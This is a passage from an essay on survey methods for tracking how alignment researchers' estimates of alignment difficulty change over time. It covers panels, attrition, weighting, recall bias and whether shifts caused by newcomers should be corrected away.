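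The wording has to stay identical across rounds, so any testing must come before the first one. AI Impacts asked test respondents to say aloud what they thought each ESPAI question meant, an inexpensive method that would work here too. If a question has to change later, the team can give a random half of the members the old version and the other half the new one for one round. The difference between the two halves' answers then measures the effect of the wording.

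Using ESPAI's difficulty question word for word would let researchers compare the panel's answers with those of conference authors. That question measures alignment's difficulty relative to other problems in AI, so the panel should also ask for a probability, such as the chance that developers could reliably control AI systems that outperform people at every job, assuming such systems exist by 2040. This assumption mostly prevents people's views about when powerful AI will arrive from affecting their answers.

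### Why a panel needs fewer people

The *standard error* of a change is the typical size of the error that chance introduces into it. Suppose answers have a standard deviation of s, and n people answer in each round. If each round has a fresh sample, the standard error of the change in the mean is

> s × √(2 / n)

If the same n people answer both times, it is

> s × √(2(1 − r) / n)

where r is the correlation between a person's two answers. The second formula follows from the variance of a difference, which is s² + s² − 2rs² for one person. As with LEAP's repeated question, lasting differences between people cancel out.

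Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, 100 people respond each year, and each person's answers in successive years have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the change in the average is then 1.6 points for a panel and 3.5 for fresh samples. If the true change were 5 points, the panel would detect it about 89% of the time and fresh samples about 29% of the time. To match the panel, fresh samples would need 500 people a year, most of the 600 or so technical staff in McAleese's count.

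*On Reuse of Clusters in Repeated Studies* (Kolenikov and Angeles, 2006) gives the formula for a partial overlap, which replaces 1 − r with 1 − (share who return × r). If three-quarters of the respondents come back, the standard error in the example is 2.2 points. The paper also finds that, for measuring change, a panel is better value unless tracking one person through both rounds costs more than 1/(1 − r) times as much as surveying two different people once each. At r = 0.8, the threshold is five times as much.

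Their formulas assume that nobody joins or leaves the population between rounds. When this is false, they suggest sampling the newcomers as a separate group, as the annual sample of entrants does. A panel also gives no extra precision about the average in a single year, or about the gap between entrants and stayers, because neither compares the same people over time.

The value of 0.8 is a guess. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) recall the political scientist Philip Converse's finding that people's answers to some survey questions varied almost randomly over time. At r = 0.2, the panel's standard error would be 3.2 points, hardly better than with fresh samples. Alignment researchers have presumably thought about the question enough to answer more consistently than Converse's respondents.

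The correlation between rounds can also be high because members repeat their old answers to seem consistent, which shrinks the calculated error but hides real changes of mind. *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* (Rettig and Struminskaya, 2023) found that some members of a German panel remembered what they had answered in the previous round. Leaving a year between rounds should help. The team could also ask 50 members the same question again after a month, when little will have happened, to see how much of the usual variation is noise.

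### One dataset, several averages

Suppose the probability question now asks for the chance that alignment fails, and 200 people answer it in the first round and 300 in the second. The 150 people who answer both times raise their average from 40% to 42%. The 50 who leave after the first round had averaged 60%, and the 150 who join in the second average 25%. The overall mean falls from 45% to 33.5%.

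The identity for stayers, entrants and leavers, derived earlier, splits up the fall:

> stayers: 42 − 40 = +2
>
> entrants: 0.5 × (25 − 42) = −8.5
>
> leavers: −0.25 × (60 − 40) = −5
>
> total: −11.5

The people who answered twice became slightly more worried, if they changed at all. With r = 0.8 and s = 25, the margin of error on their 2-point rise is about ±2.5 points. Someone who saw only the two overall means would conclude instead that researchers had become much less worried.

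A *fixed-weight average* is a compromise. The analyst divides respondents into groups, finds each group's mean in each round, and always weights these means by the groups' round 1 shares. Suppose that in round 1, 60% of respondents worked at safety organisations and gave an average estimate of 55%, while everyone else averaged 30%. In round 2, only 40% work at safety organisations, and the two means fall to 50% and 22.5%. Using the round 1 shares, the round 2 average is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 22.5 = 39%.

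So the fixed-weight average falls by 6 points although the stayers' average rose. Fixing the shares removes the effect of growth outside the safety organisations, but within each group, less worried entrants have still replaced more worried leavers. Fixed weights don't require anyone to answer twice, so a repeated survey such as ESPAI could use them, but they correct only for the characteristics that define the groups.

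A report on this panel should therefore print at least the following, with margins of error and the number of people behind each figure:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who answered | 45% | 33.5% | −11.5 |
| The 150 people who answered twice | 40% | 42% | +2 |
| Fixed weights (round 1 mix of employers) | 45% | 39% | −6 |
| Entrants | | 25% | |
| Leavers | 60% | | |

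The Forecasting Research Institute already does part of this, since it reported results on its repeated question about AI's impact for the 264 people who answered both times. Entrants should be reported separately because they will be stayers next year. If their average then rises, their initial average of 25% partly reflected inexperience.

Over many rounds, the group that has answered every time becomes very small, as it does in the economists' surveys. To get a core group of the European Central Bank's forecasters with enough answers to analyse, Johnson and colleagues chose 16 people out of more than 130, and even those had long gaps. A better method is to calculate the matched change for each pair of neighbouring rounds and add the changes up. This uses far more of the answers, though it assumes that people who skipped a round were changing their views in much the same way as those who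 didn't.

### Weighting when the groups are tiny

Some kinds of people will reply more often than others, and analysts usually correct for this with *post-stratification*. They sort everyone on the list into groups, such as "company staff who entered before 2020", and weight each answer by the number of people in the respondent's group divided by the number in that group who replied.

In a field of hundreds, weighting answers to match the field's makeup can give a few people a lot of influence. Suppose a list of 600 people includes 200 company staff, but only 10 of the 200 people who reply work at companies. Each company answer then counts 20 times and every other answer about twice. By a standard approximation, the 200 weighted answers carry as much information as 74 equally weighted ones. If one of the ten company employees changed an answer from 10% to 70%, the field's average would rise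 by 2 points.

The problem grows with each characteristic the analyst includes. Four periods of entry, four types of employer, four previous fields and three levels of training make 192 cells, or an average of fewer than two people per cell in a panel of 300. Many cells would have no respondents, which weighting cannot correct.

*Raking* avoids most of this. The analyst adjusts the weights so that the respondents match the list on employer, then on year of entry, then on each remaining characteristic. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the earlier matches, so the analyst repeats the cycle until the weights settle. Raking needs only 15 totals in this example instead of 192, but the analyst has to assume that the combinations of characteristics among respondents roughly mirror those on the list.

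LEAP's organisers weight their experts' answers by raking on seven characteristics as well as on area of expertise. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, were 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents, and raking cut their weight to 12%. Staff of leading AI labs were 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents, and raking raised their weight to 16%. Despite these large shifts in weight, raking typically left the experts' median forecast unchanged across the questions in the first three rounds, and the largest change was 0.38 standard deviations.

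That result may not carry over to alignment. The early LEAP questions were largely about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it, and ties to effective altruism probably matter more for views about losing control of AI. LEAP's measure of these ties would also barely distinguish members of an alignment panel, because it counts anybody whose work focuses on AI safety as having them.

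A better weighting variable might be whether someone has signed a public statement about the dangers of AI. Signing is closely related to opinion, and the team can look it up for people who never replied. Raking can use only characteristics known for everyone on the panel's list, because there is no census of alignment researchers to supply the totals. Weighting can't correct for a group missing from the list.

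### Finding out whether dropouts matter

A panel's answers alone can't show whether people dropping out has distorted the results, as *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (2013) points out. Franguridi, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Raking for Estimation and Inference in Panel Models with Nonignorable Attrition*, give the example of a household income survey. Families whose main earner loses a job are more likely to move and drop out, so the remaining families seem better off than the full group is. In alignment, the equivalent might be a researcher who decides the problem is under control, takes a job elsewhere and stops opening emails about it.

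Suppose that 200 people answer the first round, and half of them say alignment is harder than other problems in AI. A year later, 116 of them answer again. Of these, 72 said "harder" the first time and 72 say it now, because 8 people switched each way, so the share among returning members stays at 62%. But the team also invites people from the reserve, who come from the same original list, and only 45% of them say "harder".

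Without the reserve, a careful analyst would probably assume that whether people drop out depends only on their first answer, and weight the stayers' answers so that those who first said "harder" make up half the total. That gives a second-round figure of about 53.5%, an apparent rise of about 3.5 points when the real change was a fall of 5. Hirano, Imbens and colleagues showed in *Combining Panel Data Sets with Attrition and Refreshment Samples* that a refreshment sample lets analysts test this assumption and estimate models that don't need it.

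Franguridi and colleagues use raking to do this. The analyst starts with a table of the stayers' first and second answers, scales it to match the first round (50% "harder"), then scales it to match the reserve sample (45%), and repeats the two steps until the table matches both.

| First answer, then second answer | People who answered twice | After raking |
|---|---|---|
| Harder, then harder | 55% | 40% |
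| Harder, then not harder | 7% | 10% |
| Not harder, then harder | 7% | 5% |
| Not harder, then not harder | 31% | 45% |

The reserve sample alone shows the fall from 50% to 45%. Raking also estimates how many people moved each way, which the two percentages can't reveal. This estimate relies on each of a person's answers having a separate effect on their chance of staying in the panel. If people dropped out because they had changed their minds and felt awkward about it, the estimate would be wrong.

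The reserve also has to be fairly large. If 100 of its members answered, the margin of error on the 45% would be about ±10 points, so a real panel could detect serious bias from dropouts but not a shift as small as the one in this example. A reserve can't correct for people who refuse from the start, since they are missing from both samples. Its members are new to the questionnaire, so part of any gap between them and the stayers could arise because the stayers have had practice answering it.

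### Anonymity, money and time

A panel can't be fully anonymous, because someone has to be able to connect this year's answers with last year's. An independent survey institute could hold the list of names and give the researchers only code numbers, but a former physicist who joined a five-person team in 2016 would still be easy to recognise. Averages can also reveal individual answers. If a group of 20 has a mean of 30%, and the mean is 28% when one organisation's only member is left out, then that member answered 68%.

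The team should therefore not publish figures for groups of fewer than about ten people, and should check that nobody can work out a smaller group's figures by subtracting one table from another. This rules out some of the most interesting comparisons, such as those between small organisations. It also makes it hard to release individual answers, as Grace's team has done for ESPAI. Company staff may still worry that their employer will find out what they said, and some would refuse to take part or give an estimate that felt safer.

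The panel would be affordable. LEAP pays its experts $2,000 a year for monthly surveys, or about $167 per survey, each of which takes the median expert 44 minutes. At that rate, surveying 300 alignment researchers once a year would cost about $50,000. Other surveys pay less. ESPAI paid $50 for a much shorter questionnaire, and the Social Science Prediction Platform's *About the Forecasting Panel* offers $200 for six months in which members must complete at least 80% of 15 to 25 surveys, or between $10 and $17 for each required survey. The panel shouldn't copy the 80% rule, because it would expel the irregular members the design tries to keep. It also can't copy LEAP's rewards for accurate forecasts, because a question about alignment difficulty has no known answer to score against. Generous pay doesn't recruit everyone, and LEAP still has a shortage of staff from leading labs.

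The panel could not measure change for at least a year, or show a reliable trend for several years. But its first round would show how the difficulty estimates of new and established alignment researchers differ, a comparison no existing survey has published. If the gap were only 2 or 3 points, newcomers could hardly move the average, and there would be less reason to pay for later rounds.

### Re-contacting people who have already answered

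A cheaper and faster option, which could be done in weeks, is to resurvey people who answered an earlier survey. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 1,274 people rated the difficulty of Russell's problem. If AI Impacts has kept the link between names and answers, it could ask them the same question now. At the 24% response rate that Zhang's team got after three years, about 306 would answer again. Assuming a correlation of 0.6 between their two ratings, the margin of error on the change in their mean rating would be roughly ±0.1 on the five-point scale, which is precise enough to show whether conference authors have changed their minds since 2023.

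Re-contacting the 2023 sample would provide much less information about alignment researchers. If the people who answered again resembled that sample, only about 30 of the 306 would have thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They would also all have been publishing by 2022, so the organisers would need a separate sample of newcomers. Still, re-contacting people measures real changes of mind, and the result could be the first round of a proper panel.

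### Asking people what they used to think

The cheapest substitute is to ask people today what they believed two years ago. Unfortunately, people are bad at remembering their own opinions.

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested this with probabilities. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students in Israel how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After each trip, they unexpectedly asked the students to remember or reconstruct their answers. When the two questionnaires were two weeks apart, 67% of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and this rose to 84% when the gap was three to six months. The line fitted to typical answers implies that a student who had given such an event a 20% chance would remember saying about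 61%. The bias was weaker for events the students thought had not happened.

Nobody yet knows how alignment will turn out, so there is no outcome to distort memories in quite this way. But a striking new model or a successful safety method could have a similar effect, and people misremember their past opinions even without learning an outcome. *Vote recall* analysed a Dutch panel of 29,955 people over 53 rounds and found that the party people currently prefer affects which vote they remember casting, and that this effect grows with time. PsyPost's *2016 election study uncovers surprising unconscious memory shifts among voters* (2023) describes American participants whose memories of their earlier opinions of the candidates moved towards their current ones. Most of them didn't notice.

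If alignment researchers remember their past estimates as closer to their current ones than they were, recall questions will understate change. Someone whose estimate fell from 40% to 30%, but who remembers the earlier one as 33%, will report a fall of 3 points instead of 10. *Measuring Once Twice* compared attitudes that people recalled in 2006 with what the same people had said in 1995, and found a strong bias towards consistency and a bias in the population's overall trend. People who were more certain of their memories recalled their attitudes more accurately, but almost no other group did.

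Reminding people of what things were like doesn't necessarily help them recall what they thought at the time. Van der Vaart's *Testing a Cue-list to Aid Attitude Recall in Surveys* used a Dutch study in which young adults had said in 1987 how they would feel about being unemployed. Four years later, interviewers asked them to recall that answer, after reading half of them a list of unemployment's advantages and disadvantages. Among those who had been unemployed in 1987, the list made their recollections less accurate, and they remembered feeling more positive than they had said at the time. A list of the AI news of 2024 might similarly prompt researchers to form a new opinion about 2024 instead of recalling their old one.

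Some evidence supports recall questions. *Measuring Once Twice* found few significant differences between recalled and original attitudes when it used both to study causes. Recall may therefore be good enough for asking which kinds of researcher were more worried, but not for measuring a change of a few points in the average. Recall questions also can't reach people who have left the field unless someone has kept a list of them.

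A panel could measure how accurately alignment researchers remember their past estimates of difficulty. In the second round, members could give their current estimate and then recall the one they gave the year before. Comparing the recalled estimates with the recorded ones would show how far memories drift in this field. An analyst could use the result to judge, or roughly correct, the recollections of people who joined the panel later.

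## Should a shift caused by new people be corrected away?

Once a panel has shown how much of a change in the average comes from new people, the analyst has to decide whether to subtract that part. The argument for subtracting it goes like this:

- Readers treat a fall in the average as a sign that research has made alignment look easier.
- Research can make alignment look easier only by changing the minds of people who see the results.
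- So if the average falls and nobody has changed their mind, the fall is not a sign of progress, and a figure that includes it misleads readers.

Engelberg and colleagues give economists similar advice, but only for cases where analysts don't know why people join or leave. They also study how forecasters' expectations change, whereas most readers of an alignment survey want to know how hard the problem is.

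Readers probably do treat a falling average as a sign of progress, but some only want to know what alignment researchers think today. A funder, for example, may want to predict which projects researchers will propose next year. If 300 optimists have joined the field, the proposals will probably change, even if no existing researcher has changed their mind. Correcting for the newcomers would remove the part of the result most useful to the funder.

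### Can evidence work without changing minds?

Experts change their minds when new results arrive, though perhaps not enough. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (2021) describes an experiment in which 1,096 psychologists estimated the size of various psychological effects before several laboratories repeated the original studies. After seeing the new results, they changed their beliefs less than the evidence justified. If alignment researchers behave the same way, the change in stayers' estimates will understate what the evidence has shown.

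The physicist Max Planck was more pessimistic. He thought a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea in the academic life sciences. They identified 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. They used an algorithm that compares titles, abstracts and keywords to find the articles closest in subject to the papers each researcher had published as a senior author in their last five years. This gave them 3,076 narrow subfields that had lost an eminent researcher, which they compared with 31,142 subfields built around similar papers by eminent researchers who were still alive.

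After a star's death, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. This increase grew over time and fully offset the decline after five years. It was largest for influential work: the number of their papers that ended up in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise.

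Most of the extra papers came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, though few of them were beginners. They worked on the subfield's central questions, but drew on newer ideas and mostly did not build on the star's papers. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. They doubt that the stars had kept these people out by controlling money or journals, since only three of the 452 stars had sat on a grant panel in their last five years and only three had edited a journal.

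An analyst who followed only the existing members of these subfields would have missed much of the best new work. But the study measures papers rather than opinions, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying its findings to other sciences. The entrants did not publish more overall, so they were moving effort from one subfield to another. Earlier tests found little support for Planck's own claim that established scientists are slower to accept radical new ideas.

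A closer case comes from machine learning, the field many new alignment researchers come from. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS in the decade before 2013, when deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) began to take over the field. They scored each researcher from 0 to 100 on how closely their newer papers resembled their earlier ones. Researchers who had already been successful were slower to change direction. After the shift, an extra ten points of similarity was associated with a citation rank about two percentiles lower. They suggest that such a shift gives lower-status researchers already in the field a chance to advance without anyone leaving, because the leading researchers' expertise loses value.

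Seniority does not always make people slower to take up new ideas, however. Bao and colleagues note that senior geologists accepted plate tectonics faster than junior ones. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) finds that scientists who keep exploring new fields stay innovative throughout their careers, while specialists become less so with age.

Suppose an alignment method works much better than expected. It leads 100 machine-learning researchers to lower their estimates from 50% to 30%, and they join a field of 100 people who all still say 50%. The average falls to 40%, and the stayers' change is zero, because the evidence changed the minds only of people the first survey did not count. If the same 100 recruits had always said 30% and had joined for the salary, both surveys would have the same results, but the fall would have nothing to do with the new method.

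Even if evidence works only by changing minds, it may have changed the minds of new recruits before they joined, rather than those of researchers already in the field. To check this, an analyst needs the recruits' estimates from before they joined, which a panel made up only of alignment researchers doesn't include.

### Who is the better judge?

Subtracting the newcomers' effect makes the established researchers the standard, but they are not a neutral group. If most of them joined because they were worried, their average was higher than the average of the pool they came from, as in the earlier example (40% against 25%). Newcomers who join for other reasons move the average back towards 25%, and correcting for them would restore the original bias. The best reply is that the early recruits may have been worried because they had examined the problem more carefully than their colleagues, in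 which case 40% was the better estimate.

Newcomers and established researchers may also know different things. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, Goldman (2001) separates a subject's primary questions, which are about the subject itself, from its secondary questions, which are about the existing evidence and arguments and what leading researchers make of them. Someone who has spent three years training large models may know more about how they fail, while someone who has followed the debate since 2014 may know more about why researchers gave up on earlier proposals. Goldman counts people as experts in the strong sense only if they know a lot about both kinds of question.

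Goldman also defines knowledge here as true belief, so being an expert partly means being right, but nobody can yet check which group is right about the difficulty of alignment.

### How much do agreeing newcomers add?

Even well-informed newcomers may provide less evidence than the same number of independent researchers, because many of them share teachers, employers and sources. Goldman explains why using probabilities. Suppose a researcher calls alignment "tractable" 60% of the time if it is tractable, and 30% of the time if it isn't. One such answer doubles the odds that alignment is tractable, since 60 ÷ 30 = 2. Ten researchers who reach the same answer independently multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000.

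If researcher Y may have been influenced by researcher X, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by a different ratio:

> P(Y agrees, given that X says "tractable" and is right) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X says "tractable" and is wrong)

If Y repeats whatever X says, both probabilities are 1 and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if Y is 80% likely to agree with X whether X is right or wrong, because the ratio is still 1.

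Now suppose nine fellows share a mentor. Each repeats the mentor's view 80% of the time and otherwise judges independently, as reliably as the mentor does. Each fellow's agreement with the mentor then multiplies the odds by 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or about 1.07. All nine multiply them by about 1.8, slightly less than one independent researcher would. The mentor and fellows together raise the odds about 3.7-fold, while ten independent researchers would raise them about 1,000-fold.

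Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers can add some evidence if they choose their leader well. A fellow who compares several mentors' arguments before picking one is more likely to agree with a mentor who is right, which puts the ratio above 1.

Established researchers influence one another too. According to *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024), as members of a field come to share assumptions, methods and data, they become more likely to confirm each other's findings. Much alignment discussion has taken place on a single forum, so the established group may have fewer independent opinions than it has members.

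A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors in n people's estimates have a correlation of c with one another, their average is as reliable as the average of this many independent people:

> n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × c)

If c is 0.1, which is a guess, 100 people are worth 9.2 independent ones and 500 people are worth 9.8. Adding 400 newcomers is therefore worth less than adding one independent opinion.

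In the first invented survey, 300 established researchers average 50%, and the number of newcomers, who average 20%, grows from 100 to 500. The raw average falls from 42.5% to 31.25%. If the two groups are equally reliable and their errors are unrelated, weighting each group by the number of independent opinions it is worth gives an average of 35.4% in the first round and 34.9% in the second. The newcomers' view gets about half of the total weight in both rounds, so it should have lowered the estimate from the start, and their growing numbers are little reason to lower it further.

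*Hierarchical Fusion of Expert Opinion in the TBM* (Ha-Duong, 2008) uses a similar idea to combine 16 experts' opinions on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. The method sorts the experts into schools of thought, combines the opinions within each school, and then combines the results across schools. An alignment analyst could do the same, although deciding who belongs to which school would be contentious.

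### Three ways to double a field

Whether correcting the average helps depends on why the new people joined. Suppose 100 researchers give an average estimate of 50%, none of them change their minds, and another 100 people join.

| Who joins | Stayers | Entrants | Raw average | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who know everything the stayers know, and more | 50% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Recruits whom a company hired for their optimism | 50% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
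| A random draw from the pool the stayers came from | 50% | 46% | 48% | 48% |

If the entrants have all the stayers' evidence and some of their own, an outsider should adopt the entrants' view. The raw average of 40% is then too high, and correcting it to 50% makes the estimate worse.

If a company hires only people who think alignment is manageable, its recruits will be optimistic whether alignment is easy or hard. Their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it adds no evidence and the shift it causes should be corrected away. *Trusting Expert Consensus*, a forum post, recommends discounting experts' opinions if you could have predicted them from information that has no bearing on the truth, as the hiring policy would let you do here. The number of applicants the company turned away would be more informative. If it found its 100 optimists among 120 applicants, optimism is common among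 people who want to do this work, but if it had to interview 5,000, optimism is rare.

In the random draw, the 4-point gap is probably chance. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the gap between two groups of 100 has a standard error of 3.5 points. Removing the newcomers would make the estimate of the pool's average less precise, raising its standard error from 1.8 points with all 200 people to 2.5 with only the first 100.

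Survey results can look the same whether new entrants are better informed or were hired because they were optimistic. Reweighting the answers can't distinguish these cases, so the analyst has to find out how people entered the field and what they know.

### Which average answers which question?

The right measure of what the field now thinks is the average estimate of everyone currently in it, adjusted only for people who didn't reply. Adjusting for newcomers as well would be like excluding voters who have come of age since the last election from the results of this one.

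The stayers' change is the figure to use when asking whether the evidence has changed people's minds. It leaves out people the evidence brought into the field or persuaded to leave, so a stayers' change of zero doesn't prove that nothing was learned. It can also include changes unrelated to evidence, such as a stayer adopting a new employer's outlook.

The best estimate of how hard alignment is depends on what each group knows and how independently its members reached their views. The raw average and the stayers' average ignore both factors, so neither shows how hard the problem is. The raw average could still be closer to the truth than the stayers' average, as when better-informed people join, or further from it, as when a company hires for optimism.

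### Every average includes a judgement about who counts

The raw average also depends on a choice about whose estimates count, though analysts may regard it as neutral because it leaves the data unadjusted. It gives equal weight to everyone who meets the survey's definition of an alignment researcher, including someone who qualified last month, and no weight to anyone else. Using fixed weights from the first round assumes that the field's makeup that year was the right one, but nothing about that year makes its mix of people especially wise.

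The choice of year can decide the direction of a trend. Suppose the established researchers' average estimate in the invented survey rises by 5 points and the newcomers' falls by 5. With the first round's shares (75% established, 25% newcomers), the overall average rises by 2.5 points. With the second round's shares (37.5% and 62.5%), it falls by 1.25 points. Both results count as corrected for composition, because each calculation holds the mix of people constant.

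Goldman argues that a smaller camp can outweigh a larger rival if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other, and this applies to alignment too. His example is that creationists would not become more credible by outnumbering evolutionary scientists. In alignment, though, each side can accuse the other of following its leaders, and there is no agreed body of results to settle the matter.

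The case for publishing several averages is that readers have different questions and will disagree about who the experts are. Philosophers already do this. A survey asked professional philosophers the same questions in 2009 and 2020, and PhilPeople, which hosts the results, compares the two years for departments of similar standing, for the same departments, and for the same people. On whether people can know anything without relying on experience, the lead of "yes" over "no" widened by 8.6 percentage points across the similar departments, but the people who answered both times moved the other way, so a single published figure would have hidden one of these shifts.

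Publishing several figures also lets people quote whichever one suits them. The organisers can limit this by choosing the headline figure before they see the responses and by printing the question each figure answers beside it. They would still have to defend their choice of headline figure, but readers who disagree about who counts as an expert could use a different figure.
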